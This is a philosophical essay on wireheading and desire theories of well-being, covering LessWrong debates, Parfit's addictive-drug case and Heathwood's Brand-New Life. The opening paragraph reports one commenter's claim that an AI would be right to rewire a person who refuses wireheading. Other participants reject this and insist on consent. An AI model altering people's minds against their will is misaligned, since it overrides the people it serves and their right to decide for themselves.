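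One reader called a preference against wireheading neurotic. He argued that wireheading has no sharp boundary and that there are many possible improvements to a mind. You would welcome the smallest, and after receiving it you would welcome the next. Just short of complete wireheading, you would see clearly that the final step was worth taking. He concluded that if you refuse the whole series at the start, you must have a false picture of it, and an AI would be right to fix you as a doctor treats a depressed patient.

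Sotala answered that his main objection to wireheading was to simply existing and doing nothing else. He would mind much less if he could be almost perfectly happy nearly all the time and still be motivated to do many different things. This is a good reply because it identifies the step he would refuse: he could accept every increase in pleasure until one took away his motivation. The series leads to wireheading only if each step attracts the person who has taken the previous one, but an engineer could easily arrange that by changing Sotala's desires a little each time.

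### False predictions, false beliefs and wants

The word "mistaken" can mean several different things. A teacher might refuse an electrode because she thinks it would feel like a mild headache. If it would actually feel wonderful, her prediction is false, and trying the device would correct it. The child in Jeff Kaufman's *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), who points at a glowing coal and shouts "Want!", makes the same kind of mistake with a worse outcome.

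Alternatively, the teacher may say she refuses because she wants to go on teaching, when in fact she doesn't care much about teaching and is afraid of surgery. If the clinic offered her the same bliss in a pill, she would take it. Her belief about what she wants is false even before she tries wireheading.

But perhaps the teacher knows how the current would feel, understands her own motives, and wants to keep teaching. Her desire doesn't describe the world, so it can't be true or false. If she loses it after the operation, she has changed, but that doesn't show she never had it.

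Sotala's argument is sound for a want of this last kind, but his title also suggests that people can't have false beliefs about what they want. A commenter pointed out the gap. Someone can want something on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday without contradiction, as ordinary regrets and changes of mind show. But if she believes on Monday that she wants something, it doesn't follow that she does. Sotala accepted the point. He said that on a broader definition people can be mistaken about their wants, and that he had wrongly assumed his narrower one was clear from the context.

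Other readers were harsher. One was surprised that a site called Less Wrong was not more suspicious of a claim that people can't be wrong about a whole category of statements. Another said that we can be wrong about our own motives. A third tried to defend a weaker claim, that nobody could be completely wrong about their own values because they are the only source of information about them. He compared this to someone who thinks penguins are tiny insects that burrow in the Sahara, and who therefore isn't wrong about penguins but isn't talking about them at all. He admitted that he couldn't get the analogy to work fully. His claim also overlooks other people, who can see what we do and sometimes understand our motives better than we do.

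### Which changes count as learning

Wei Dai suggested sorting the ways a want can change, drawing on another forum member's list. The examples in this table are new, but the categories and verdicts are his.

| How the want changes | Example | Wei Dai's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | Working out that two of one's aims conflict | Acceptable |
| Updating on new evidence | Tasting the blue ice cream | Acceptable |
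| Correcting a past error in reasoning | Noticing a mistake in a budget | Acceptable |
| Forgetting information | No longer remembering why one left a job | It depends |
| Making a new error in reasoning | Misjudging a risk | Unacceptable |
| Unintended physical change | Brain damage | Unacceptable |
| Intended physical change | An operation to remove a craving | It depends |
| Other | | It depends |

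Wei Dai classed his own argument as a case of new evidence, because the AI would ask only what you would want if you knew how wireheading felt. If you knew how anti-wireheading felt, you would not want it. You would want it only after surgeons had rewired you, a change Wei Dai compared to brain damage. So Sotala's anti-wirehead example refutes the argument from the wireheaded self's approval, but not Wei Dai's argument.

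Sotala therefore needed another reply. He questioned whether knowing how something feels could change what a person wants in the way Wei Dai supposed. Remembering that we were happy doesn't make us that happy again. A memory may bring a faint version of the old feeling, a longing to repeat it, bitterness that we can't, or nothing at all. Sotala argued that if the AI adds only the memory, with no emotion or motivation attached, the person's preferences will stay the same, because the memory just stores in another format what she already believed about the pleasure.

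This gives Wei Dai a difficult choice. If the simulated memory creates no longing in the person, it may change nothing. If it creates a strong one, the longing itself may change her mind, and it could be the same craving that Olds's rats had. We would want to know whether she had learned something or become addicted. A participant in the original thread had a similar worry about trying wireheading in person, which he refused for the same reason that he refused heroin. Wei Dai replied that an AI could find out what he would prefer without his having to try it. That removes the risk to him, but the AI must still decide which effects of the experience count as information.

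Sotala's argument may be too broad, however. People do learn from experience how much something matters, as new parents often say they have, and not everything they learn is a craving. Wei Dai objected that knowing wireheading is "the best" isn't full knowledge, even in the abstract, because we don't know how good the best is. Sotala granted this but doubted that more exact information would sway many people who decline. It might sway some, and the AI could change their minds just by giving them that information. By the end of the exchange, neither claimed to know how most well-informed people would choose.

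Wei Dai didn't want to force anyone either. A commenter called rwallace had thought he shared denisbider's view that altering people could be justified by their later preferences. Wei Dai said he meant only that people who don't know what wireheading feels like perhaps shouldn't be so sure they would refuse it. In rwallace's view, rewiring was acceptable only with informed consent given beforehand, except for people too disabled to consent. He thought that whether life should contain more than wireheading was a matter of personal preference, and that whether anyone may impose their answer by force was a separate moral question. Sotala went further and doubted whether it was right to update someone's mind even with true information if they didn't want it.

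### What people would want if they knew more

The dispute mattered in practice to people on LessWrong because Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Sotala argues that his conclusion makes any such scheme tricky. An AI could predict what we would want if we were more intelligent, but it could equally predict what we would want after some other alteration to our brains, so the scheme needs a basis for treating one alteration as more acceptable than another.

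Sotala thinks that an obvious answer, allowing only the changes we would consent to now, has pitfalls too, and he mentions the anti-wirehead again. Presumably he means that after the surgery the anti-wirehead would refuse to be changed back. A rule of present consent protects a person's current wants, even if they result from an earlier injury.

One commenter objected to judging the future by our present preferences alone, since some people expect their values to change and don't mind. Judging it by the preferences we will have at the time seemed no better, because lobotomies and addictive wireheading can alter those preferences. Another reader suggested using both sets of preferences and going by the more pessimistic result. That requires comparing the two results, but the numbers representing a person's preferences have no fixed zero or unit. If U represents them, so does aU + b for any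 positive a and any b.

Suppose a woman now scores ordinary life at 10 and wireheading at 2, but after being wireheaded would score ordinary life at 3 and wireheading at 9. The lower score is 3 for ordinary life and 2 for wireheading, so the pessimistic rule favours ordinary life. If we add 5 to both of her present scores, they become 15 and 7 and still represent the same preferences. But the lower scores are now 3 for ordinary life and 7 for wireheading, so the rule favours wireheading. To use the rule, we would first need a way to compare the strength of her present wants with the strength of her later ones.

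Even if the AI adds only knowledge and intelligence, the result may depend on the order in which it adds them. A commenter on Sotala's post explained that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so one could increase its parts in different orders. The facts a person learns first, how well she absorbs them, and the feelings she associates with them could all affect what she comes to want. Suppose a woman first learns how blissful the electrode feels and later reads about users who lost touch with their families. She may decide that the bliss is worth the loss. If she had read about the families first, she might have seen the bliss as a lure and not wanted the electrode, even though she would have ended up knowing the same facts.

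The commenter thought an AI that considered every possible order would make little progress before the results diverged too much to be useful, except in a few areas where they agreed. Another reader proposed changing people only in ways they already want to change, and repeating this until they want no further changes. He noticed that his proposal had the same problem, because different orders would probably lead to different stopping points. Someone else was less worried because he wanted only a "nice and tolerable" future, not the single best one.

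That answer may be good enough for a plan, but it doesn't help much with welfare. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. If those desires depend on the order in which she learns things, there may be no fact about whether she would want the electrode, and so, on their theory, no fact about whether it would be good for her. They could say that wireheading benefits someone only if she would want it whatever the order. This would give a clear verdict when every order leads to the same desire, but probably not for many of the people in this debate.

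### The debate in 2011 and 2012

In 2011 another member of LessWrong collected all the arguments against wireheading they could find and said none was remotely persuasive. They didn't endorse wireheading, but couldn't understand what other people meant by valuing things outside their own minds. The poster suspected that people confuse their feelings about predicted states of the world with caring about those states. If the poster wanted something and getting it brought no rewarding feeling, they would conclude that they had predicted badly and give it up.

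This argument treats every want that doesn't lead to pleasure as a false prediction, so the poster needs to show that people who want real discoveries or real friends were predicting pleasure. Yudkowsky predicted less pleasure from science than from the pill and still chose science. One reader replied with a parody of the post that replaced wireheading with torture and reward with punishment. The parody suggests that if "I can't understand why you value that" were a good objection to caring about the world, it would be an equally good objection to caring whether we are in pain.

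In another exchange in the same discussion, a commenter guessed that people reject wireheading because the part of them that makes long-term plans wants to stay in control. The poster replied that they didn't care about control. They had meditated, had lucid dreams and tried some drugs, and wireheading had always sounded to them like freedom from suffering. Both may have reported their wants accurately. That would explain why the two sides found each other so puzzling, and it would mean that each could learn a great deal from the other without either having been mistaken.

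Writing in 2012, Kaufman imagines a society in which most people work for fifteen years, buy an electrode at thirty and spend the rest of their lives in bliss, while a few refuse. If only happiness matters, the refusers' wishes hardly count, and the government might even be obliged to wire them up against their will. He finds this repellent and asks whether satisfying preferences is what matters instead. In a footnote he adds that he would have to mean present preferences. If future ones count as well, someone who hates the idea now might, once forced, have an even stronger preference that the stimulation never stop.

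However, a theory that counts only current preferences doesn't protect everyone. Kaufman imagines visiting a society where women drink heavily during pregnancy. When he tells them about the harm, they believe him but reply that "the baby doesn't care". The fetus has no preferences yet, so the theory gives no weight to the suffering of the child it will become. If we count future preferences to protect the child, we seem to have to count the wirehead's later approval too.

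A commenter on Kaufman's essay distinguished the two cases. The child will exist and have preferences whatever the mother drinks, and drinking makes them harder to satisfy, but the wirehead's preference for the current will exist only if someone forces the electrode on her. Leaving her alone is therefore like deciding not to have a child, and frustrates nobody's preferences. The commenter also used Parfit's idea of preferences about one's life as a whole, and said that changing someone's preferences so radically is almost the same as killing her. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since people also survive conversions and falling in love. Kaufman was undecided. He thought happiness matched his intuitions better than preferences did, and that where it didn't match, the intuitions might be wrong.

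### Wants that can't be false and lives that go badly

The anti-wirehead makes no factual error when he prefers his agony, but he wants something that seems bad for him, like the well-informed woman who refuses antibiotics. So even if the teacher who refuses the electrode is right about how it would feel and about her own motives, it doesn't follow that refusing is better for her. A hedonist can accept everything Sotala says about wanting and still hold that the teacher is missing an enormous benefit.

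If the teacher's wanting the current afterwards doesn't show that she was wrong to refuse it, then by Sotala's reasoning her refusal doesn't show that she is wrong to want it afterwards. Her later enthusiasm can't be discounted just because an electrode caused it, since upbringing and evolution caused her love of teaching and she didn't choose those either. But her attachment to teaching presumably depends on what happens in the classroom, and would fade if she found that her pupils learned nothing from her, while her craving for the current would last whatever it did to her. This is a reason to trust the attachment more as a guide to her good, though someone who thinks only pleasure is good would question whether either attitude is relevant.

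For a hedonist, the wirehead's reports of pleasure are better evidence of whether she has gained than her wants are, and the same was true of B-19. Her reports would be worthless as evidence only if the device made her report pleasure she didn't feel, and Sotala gives no reason to think every device would do that.

One commenter on Sotala's post went further. He thought it silly to worry only about our present preferences, and said that we should change our preferences to make them easier to satisfy, because our future selves matter just as much. Another reader pointed out that nothing is easier to satisfy than a rock. The commenter could reply that a rock has no desires to fulfil, and that he was recommending a mind with simple desires that are always fulfilled. He would then have to explain why giving someone a desire and fulfilling it does that person any good.

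## Adding a desire and satisfying it: Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit imagined an addictive drug to show that giving a person a desire and then fulfilling it may do her no good. The example appears in Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asks which of a person's desires should count if how well her life goes depends on what she wants. He does not try to decide between theories of self-interest, which he says would take at least a book.

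Parfit tests Preference-Hedonism, which counts only a person's desires about her own experience at the time, and the Success Theory, which counts all her desires about her own life but no others.

The Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life, and Parfit considers a way around this restriction. Someone could want to live a life in which all her desires come true, and then claim that a stranger's recovery is part of her own life. Parfit replies that this isn't really a desire about her life. When he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut a cheek, but this doesn't change Confucius. A craving for an injection plainly concerns the life of the person who has it, so the Success Theory has to count it.

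### How a summative theory adds up desires

Each theory has a summative version, which gives every desire a number for its strength. The number is positive if the desire is fulfilled and negative if it is not, and the total measures how well the life goes:

Total = strengths of all fulfilled desires − strengths of all unfulfilled desires

Suppose a man wants a promotion with strength 6 and wants to learn to swim with strength 3. If he gets the promotion but never learns to swim, these two desires contribute 6 − 3 = 3 to his life's total. Halving the unit would turn this into 12 − 6 = 6, but it would also double the total for every other life, so the ranking of lives would stay the same.

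The formula leaves open whether a desire should count for more if the person has it for longer. Parfit thinks the Success Theory may have to give longer-held desires more weight, because it counts past desires, and he suspects that this is a weakness. The question doesn't arise for Preference-Hedonism, because it counts only what people want, at each moment, about their experience at that moment. Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists give stronger desires more weight, but that they agree less about duration.

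### The injection

Parfit imagines telling someone who accepts a summative theory that he is about to make her life go better. He will inject her with an addictive drug, after which she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't fulfil it within an hour. Parfit will give her ample supplies, so she will always be able to fulfil it in time. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she will spend the rest of her days as she does now.

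She gains no pleasure, suffers no withdrawal and gives up none of her other activities, so only her desires are left to consider. Parfit supposes that she would prefer not to become an addict and would always regret it afterwards, though neither the preference nor the regret would be very strong. She might dislike the idea of being addicted to anything, and would have to remember to carry her supplies. Her craving each morning could be far stronger than these reservations.

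Suppose the craving has a strength of 10, her wish not to be addicted has a strength of 2, and she lives for another 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The table below shows the totals if we count the wish once for each day she has it. It leaves out the rest of her life, which is the same either way.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Morning cravings | 0 | 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 |
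| Wish not to be addicted | 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 | 10,000 × −2 = −20,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 |

The drug leaves her 60,000 better off. If we count the wish only once, the totals are 2 without the drug and 99,998 with it, so the gain is larger. On the daily count, the injection would be a loss only if her wish had a strength of more than 5. The drug frustrates a wish that would otherwise have come true, so the wish's strength counts twice against the craving's 10. Parfit stipulates that her wish is much weaker than the craving, so on a summative theory, giving her the drug does her a favour.

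Parfit finds this implausible, and says one need not be a hedonist to think that having and fulfilling these cravings is in no way better for her. Even more strangely, the theory implies that a stronger dose that made the craving return every waking hour would benefit her many times as much, although she would only be giving herself more injections that she doesn't enjoy and would rather not need.

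### Ignoring unwanted desires

The obvious repair is to exclude any desire that a person would prefer not to have. The addict would rather not have her cravings, so fulfilling them would not count. Her wish to be free of them would still count, so the injection would make her life slightly worse.

Parfit rejects this because it would imply that great pain can't be bad for someone, which is absurd. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, but she would also prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't mind the state it wouldn't be painful. The repaired theory would therefore ignore her desire for the pain to stop.

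The argument relies on Parfit's own account of pain, as Heathwood points out. Someone who thinks pain is a distinctive sensation could object that the sufferer wants to lose the sensation and has no complaint about her desire to be rid of it. But the sufferer would presumably accept a drug that stopped her minding the sensation without changing it, which suggests she would be glad to lose the desire too.

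A narrower repair avoids the objection by ignoring an unwanted desire when it is fulfilled but still counting it against a life when it is not. The addict would then gain nothing from her injections, while the person in pain would be as badly off as we think she is. Parfit allows that other revisions might work, though he doesn't discuss this one. But suppose a man brought up to think dancing sinful wishes he had no desire to dance, and then loves every minute of it when he does. The narrower repair implies that dancing does him no good unless it satisfies some other desire.

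### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit prefers a global theory, which counts only preferences about one's whole life, or about a part of it considered as a whole. Both Preference-Hedonism and the Success Theory can take this form. The addict has a global preference not to become addicted, and later one to be cured. Her desire for an injection on a particular morning is local, so it does not count. Parfit's reason is that she already took such desires into account when she formed her view of the addiction. On this theory, the injection is therefore worse for her. A stronger craving would not change this unless it changed her global preference.

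A global theory can also explain why an addict is better off with her supplies than without them. She can prefer having no addiction to an addiction with supplies, and prefer that to an addiction without them. A global theory follows this ranking without adding up the doses. In an online discussion of the case, one participant inferred from the benefit of having supplies that enough doses would make the addiction worthwhile. If becoming an addict makes her worse off by 50 and each dose is worth 10, she breaks even after five doses and gains from every later one. But a dose can be much better than missing a dose without making the addiction a gain. Someone with a leaking roof is better off emptying the bucket, but however often she empties it, she is no better off than if the roof were sound.

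Parfit's other argument against summative theories compares two lives he might have. In one he lives for fifty years, is very happy, achieves great things, and loves many people who love him. In the other he lives for an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day and nothing bad. If each excellent year is worth 100 and each drab year 1, the fifty years total 5,000, and the drab life has a higher total from its 5,001st year. Parfit doesn't believe that the drab life would be better for him, and thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he had. A global theory would therefore favour the shorter life. He compares the case to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

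Heathwood replies that a summative theory counts global preferences as well as local ones. If Parfit spent the drab life constantly wishing he had the other one, this frustrated wish might outweigh his few small pleasures, making the drab life worse on a summative theory too. To avoid this, we have to suppose that in the drab life he takes each day as it comes and has no global preferences. The summative theory does then favour the drab life, and Heathwood argues that this is the correct result. A life twice as long as the excellent one, with each year about 95 per cent as good, seems better than the original. A life twice as long again, and only slightly less good each year, seems better still. After ninety such steps, each year would be only about 1 per cent as good as at the start. If every life in the series is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

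This is a serious difficulty for Parfit, because he would probably prefer each life to the one before it. If he still preferred the first to the last, his global preferences would be circular, and a theory that followed all of them would contradict itself. Heathwood notes that J. M. E. McTaggart accepted the long, drab life as early as 1927 and blamed our reluctance on a failure to imagine very long times. But Parfit could deny that every step is an improvement. Lives don't have to get worse gradually, and at some point a loss of 5 per cent might mean that he no longer loved anyone or achieved anything that mattered to him. He might reasonably refuse that step, however many years it added.

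### Which preferences are global

The definition of a global preference is obscure, and Heathwood thinks it may not exclude the addict's cravings. When she wakes up wanting an injection, she can think about that injection as a whole, and it is a part of her life, so her desire for it seems to fit the definition. But some very important desires don't clearly fit. In a later printing of the book, Parfit recalls hoping as a young man to become a philosopher. Few desires seem bigger than the desire for a particular career, but it isn't about one's whole life.

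Parfit's remark that the addict has already taken her cravings into account suggests another definition of a global desire. Perhaps a desire is global if it doesn't conflict with a higher-order desire (a desire about which desires to have). Heathwood warns that this may bring back the problem about pain, since the sufferer would rather not have the desire for relief.

A defender could try to be more precise by counting only preferences between different courses a life could take, formed by considering the desires each would contain. The addict's preference for a life without the drug would qualify, but her desire for this morning's dose would not. Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher would count if it involved preferring a life in philosophy to the lives he could otherwise have had. But many people seldom form such preferences, and babies and animals presumably never do. If only these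 preferences mattered, the theory would not imply anything about whether Olds's rats were well off. Nor would it imply anything about the well-being of a person who took each day as it came and hated most of them, unless we asked what she would prefer if she thought about it.

Global preferences also raise a problem about self-sacrifice. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines a runaway trolley about to kill five workers. You can divert it onto a side track, but you are standing there. You decide that your life matters no more than each of theirs, and you pull the lever. This is the outcome you most want, but it is surely not the best one for you. A summative theory can explain why, because you would have fulfilled many more desires if you had lived. A theory that goes by your preference between the two outcomes seems to imply that dying was in your interest.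 Heathwood compares the trolley and the drug to Scylla and Charybdis, because a desire theorist who avoids one problem risks running into the other.

Parfit can partly answer this with the Success Theory. Your wish that the five should live isn't about your own life, so he can set it aside and ask what you would prefer for yourself, which is presumably to survive. But a firefighter may enter a burning house partly because she wants to have been brave, which is a preference about her own life. If she prefers a short, brave life to a long, timid one, a global Success Theory implies that the short one is better for her.

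### Whether a fulfilled craving must be pleasant

Heathwood also doubts that Parfit's case is possible. The addict strongly wants an injection, knows when she is getting it, and still wants it during it, yet she is supposed to feel no pleasure. This is hard to imagine, and it conflicts with Parfit's later remark in the appendix that it is plausible to count whatever someone wants to experience as truly pleasant for that person. On that view, if the addict wants the experience of the injection while she has it, Parfit can't stipulate that it isn't pleasant.

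To avoid the contradiction, suppose instead that the craving vanishes the instant the needle goes in. The addict then has no desire about the experience while it lasts, so even on Parfit's account it need not be pleasant. But the craving was a desire about her own life, and she has fulfilled it. A summative Success Theory that, like Parfit's, counts desires people no longer have, even the desires of the dead, must also count this one.

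The change does not preserve the objection to Preference-Hedonism, which counts only desires about present experience. But Parfit might defend that objection by describing the injection as he describes Freud's torment, as an experience that someone prefers to have but would not ordinarily call pleasant. Preference-Hedonism would then have to count the injection in her favour, and his objection to the summative version would stand.

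Heathwood thinks nothing is wrong with what Parfit does to the addict if the injection is pleasant in the ordinary sense. A friend who introduces you to coffee gives you a new desire every morning and the means to fulfil it, and this seems kind. Heathwood suggests that the word "addiction" distorts our judgement. By the standard definitions he cites, an addiction causes distress or serious trouble, and Parfit's drug causes neither as long as the supplies last.

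The addict wishes she were free of the drug, whereas most coffee drinkers are content. Heathwood compares her to someone whose strict religious upbringing left her objecting to innocent pleasures she regularly enjoys. It would be best for her to lose the objection. If she can't, and the objection is weaker than her desire for the pleasures, she is better off enjoying them and putting up with her disapproval. The argument is persuasive about the pleasures, and it shows that a global theory can give too much weight to a weak or irrational preference about one's life.

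The comparison with coffee depends on people enjoying coffee. A friend could instead give you a strong urge to swallow a tasteless capsule every morning. The capsule doesn't wake you up, and taking it gives you no satisfaction. This is harmless, but it is hard to see why you should thank your friend. Parfit's case is meant to be like the capsule, so the comparison with coffee doesn't show that fulfilling such an urge would be good for you.

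In an earlier paper, Heathwood had set the drug aside, remarking that it might be a case of "artificial arousal". But the craving's artificial origin can't be the whole problem, because a friend who introduces you to coffee also sets out to create a desire. Unlike coffee, the drug has nothing about it that appeals to you.

### Two senses of desire

In a 2019 paper, Heathwood bases a new version of desire theory on this lack of appeal. He distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to act to get it. In the other sense, she is genuinely attracted to it and feels some enthusiasm at the prospect. He argues that only desires in the second sense affect how well her life goes.

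He takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to go for a walk in the country. As he gets up, a note arrives from an acquaintance who is badly depressed and relies on his company. With a sinking heart, the man goes to visit his acquaintance. He could truthfully say that he didn't want to go at all. Yet nobody forced him, so there must also be a sense in which he wanted to go more than he wanted to walk. The visit fulfils a behavioural desire, but it was the walk that attracted him.

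The addict's craving may be purely behavioural. Heathwood compares it to Warren Quinn's case of a man who has a disposition to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and turning on the radio holds no appeal for him. Quinn thought that the disposition gave him no reason to turn on radios. Heathwood adds that if doing so benefited the man, he would have a reason, so it must not benefit him. If the addict reaches for her syringe in the same way, her 10,000 injections add nothing to her welfare, and the summative theory no longer implies that Parfit has helped her.

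But if the injection does appeal to her, and still does while she is having it, Heathwood accepts that the drug benefits her. He thinks that being genuinely attracted to something while believing that one has it amounts to taking pleasure in it. So a version of the drug that produced genuine attraction would also produce pleasure, and would be much more like coffee. The summative theory gives a plausible answer in both cases, provided that it adds up only the right desires.

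The distinction also affects the numbers in the table. Heathwood measures the strength of a behavioural desire by what a person would choose, but choices may reveal only the order of her desires. They might show that the addict would give up lunch for an injection, but not that her craving has a strength of 10 and her wish to be cured a strength of 2. Attraction seems to come in degrees that a person can feel, though nobody has an exact way to measure them. We couldn't work out Parfit's sum without some comparison of strengths.

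Heathwood's reply to the drug case seems to be the best one, partly because it isn't designed only for addicts. What moves someone to act is not always a guide to what does her good. This explains why someone who badly wants the last slice of pizza but gives it to a friend has made a small sacrifice, even though she did what she chose to do. The reply also fits the evidence from Berridge and others about wanting and liking, since a rat can work hard for a reward without showing more signs of enjoying it.

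Some cravings are hard to classify. Heathwood describes a smoker who is trying to quit and spends a month longing for cigarettes. He treats this longing as genuine attraction, so it counts in favour of smoking, at least during that month, though not once we consider the man's later health. Other addicts feel dragged towards a drug they no longer look forward to. Many people presumably move between these states or feel some of both, so anyone who counts only attraction has to decide how much of a craving to include.

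Heathwood considers the objection that he has excluded too much. A perfectly cool being might play chess in order to win, even though winning holds no appeal for it and losing doesn't bother it. Heathwood argues that nothing can benefit such a being, and compares it to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Readers may disagree because they picture Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things and even cries. If Heathwood is right, having a goal and achieving it is not enough to make anyone's life go better.

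### A drug that also changes global preferences

Parfit's drug changes what the addict wants each morning, but not her preference about her life. Before the injection she didn't want to become an addict, and afterwards she wants to be cured, so she can judge the change by a standard she had all along. Parfit favours the global theory for cases like this, in which a person would prefer the same alternative whichever way her life went.

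Suppose a modified version of the drug also removes her regret. It gives her the same morning craving and a strong, settled preference for a life that includes the injections. She has thought about the alternative and would refuse a cure. Before the injection she had a global preference of strength 2 against being an addict, and now she has one of strength 9 in favour of it. The new preference is about her life as a whole, so under the global theory we can't dismiss it as merely local.

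Elsewhere in the appendix, Parfit compares an evening spent reading *King Lear* with an evening at a party. He holds that if someone would be glad of either choice but much gladder of one, that one is better for her. By this test, injections of the improved drug seem to benefit the addict, and the manufacturer only had to add one more preference to get this result. The global theory explains why we shouldn't add up thousands of unwanted cravings, but it gives no reason to object to a drug that also makes her want them.

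In the same online discussion of Parfit's drug, a participant raised this problem for wireheading. He had used the global theory to explain why changing someone's desires could be bad for her, and he asked what would happen if the device also gave her a global preference to be wireheaded. He answered that we can have moral rules about which kinds of creature it is good to create, and that creating one with such a preference is always bad, however satisfied its life. That may be a reason not to build the device, but it doesn't show whether its user is worse off, because a rule against creating certain creatures could be correct even if every one of them had an excellent life.

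A global theorist could answer the question about welfare by giving priority to the preference the person had first. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* similarly suggests that Arneson's pill could be worse for him if he would rather honour his present attachments. But coming first does not make a preference global. The addict's old and new preferences both concern her life as a whole, so the definition gives no reason to favour either.

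We also can't settle the matter by asking which life she prefers, because her answer depends on whether she has had the injection. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar difficulty for the proposal that preferences should break ties between good lives, because we would still have to decide which preference breaks the tie. Someone who says the improved drug harms the addict must therefore explain why her earlier preference should count for more than her current one.

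## Replacing a person's desires: which desires measure the two lives

Choosing how to spend an evening can raise the same problem as the improved drug, because a person may prefer whichever option she has chosen. Parfit imagines that he could enjoy a party with friends or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Knowing what both would be like, he stays at home and never regrets it, which seems to show that reading gave him the better evening. But if he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either, and the same reasoning would show that the party was better. Parfit points out that a theory based only on the chooser's actual preferences therefore implies that each evening would have been better than the other.

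Parfit's solution is to compare how strongly the person would prefer each evening if he chose it. Suppose he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party (strength 2) but very glad to have stayed in and read (strength 8). Reading is then better for him, even if he goes to the party and is glad of it all night. So someone can be content with a choice for the rest of their life and still have missed a better alternative. Some theories imply that neither evening is better when the two preferences conflict. Parfit finds that implausible if one preference would be much stronger than the other.

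Heathwood describes the disagreement using Eden Lin's labels. On the same-world view, we measure each possible life by the desires the person would have in that life. On the actual-world view, we measure all of a person's possible lives by the desires she actually has. Heathwood explains that Parfit judges how good the party would be for him only by what he would want at the party. Parfit needs the desires from both evenings only because he is comparing the two, though his wording can suggest that he applies both sets to each evening.

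### The Brand-New Life

The choice of an evening matters little, so Heathwood tests the two views on a whole life. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, where you would do a job that doesn't interest you among people you don't want to know. You would never see your home, friends or family again. You would also get a "complacency pill", which would gradually make you want the new city, friends and job, and stop longing for what you left. Your present life is good, with some disappointments, but the new one would fulfil far more of the desires you would have in it. The pill works slowly so that you would survive the change even if remaining the same person requires some psychological continuity.

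Heathwood borrows the pill example from Bricker's 1980 paper *Prudence*, which is about how to judge a life when the person's ideas of the good at different times conflict radically. The table gives invented scores for Heathwood's case on a summative theory.

| | Scored by your old desires | Scored by your new desires |
|---|---|---|
| Old life | 60 | 5 |
| Brand-New Life | −40 | 90 |

On the same-world view, we measure each life by the desires you would have in it. The Brand-New Life scores 90 and the old life 60, so the Brand-New Life is better whether or not you accept the offer. On the actual-world view, we measure both lives by the desires you actually have, which depend on your choice. If you decline, you keep your old desires, and the old life is better by 60 to −40. If you accept, you have the new desires, and the Brand-New Life is better by 90 to 5. Heathwood calls this bizarre and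 perhaps incoherent, because the Brand-New Life would be worse for you only as long as you didn't choose it.

Most people who are attached to their friends and work wouldn't consider the offer, and Heathwood says he wouldn't either. Yet he accepts that the new life would be better for him. These positions are consistent because a theory of welfare doesn't by itself imply that refusing the better life is irrational. Part of his case for the same-world view is that the alternative leads to contradictions like the one about *King Lear*. He also describes a man who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine and prefers his usual food, though it barely excites him. If the man tried the new food, he would love it and be very glad he had. Judged by his current desires, the usual meal is better for him, which seems wrong.

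A defender of the actual-world view can reply that most diners want to enjoy their meals. The new cuisine would fulfil that desire better than their usual food, just as Sotala could switch to the blue ice cream without changing what he ultimately wanted. Heathwood's case therefore needs a diner who wants his usual dish and has no general desire to enjoy his food. Even this diner seems to be missing something, but we think so because he would enjoy the new cuisine. If he came to crave it and ate it every night without pleasure, few of us would think he had gained. The example gives stronger support to the claim that new pleasures benefit people than to the broader claim that fulfilling new desires does.

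Heathwood would resist this separation, because on his account of pleasure, a diner who wants the food and knows he is eating it must get some pleasure from it. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), Heathwood concludes that the best versions of hedonism and desire theory are the same theory. On this view, the Brand-New Life is also more pleasant, which makes its advantage easier to believe. If his account of pleasure is wrong, the pill might make you unwilling to leave the new city without making you enjoy it.

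### Desires that change without a pill

One way to keep the actual-world verdict stable is to judge both lives by the desires you have when the billionaire makes his offer. That standard would apply even to decades in which you no longer have those desires. Change in desires over time is a problem for this approach. The philosopher Richard Brandt defended a desire theory in 1979, but by 1982 he had decided that no version could deal with such change.

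Heathwood illustrates the problem with a man who has always wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the party, his taste changes for good and he wants easy listening. If we add up his desires over the years, fifty years of wanting rock and roll may outweigh a week of wanting something else, so it would be best for him to sit through music he no longer wants. Counting only what a person wants at the moment of decision is no better. Someone may want the simple game of pushpin today, but poetry from tomorrow until he dies. Giving him pushpin for life and no poetry would not benefit him.

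Brandt gave up desire theory because of such cases. Heathwood thinks it needs only one restriction: a fulfilled desire counts only if the person has it when it is fulfilled. On this view, the man with the party does best with easy listening, and the other man does best with poetry. In the Brand-New Life, your longing for your old friends counts against the move for as long as you feel it, but once the pill ends the longing, their absence no longer makes you worse off.

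This restriction excludes some desires that Parfit wanted to keep. If only simultaneous desires count, the exile's failure as a parent can't make his life worse when his children's lives go wrong only after his death. Heathwood prefers a still stricter version, on which a desire benefits someone only while she believes it is fulfilled. The birthday boy then gains from every year in which he looks forward to rock and roll, and from looking forward to easy listening after his taste has changed. But a person in Nozick's tank who wrongly believes she has written a novel gains as much as a real novelist who wants to have written one just as much. Heathwood's version deals with changing desires, but it gives up the distinction between real and illusory fulfilment that led many philosophers to prefer desire theory to hedonism.

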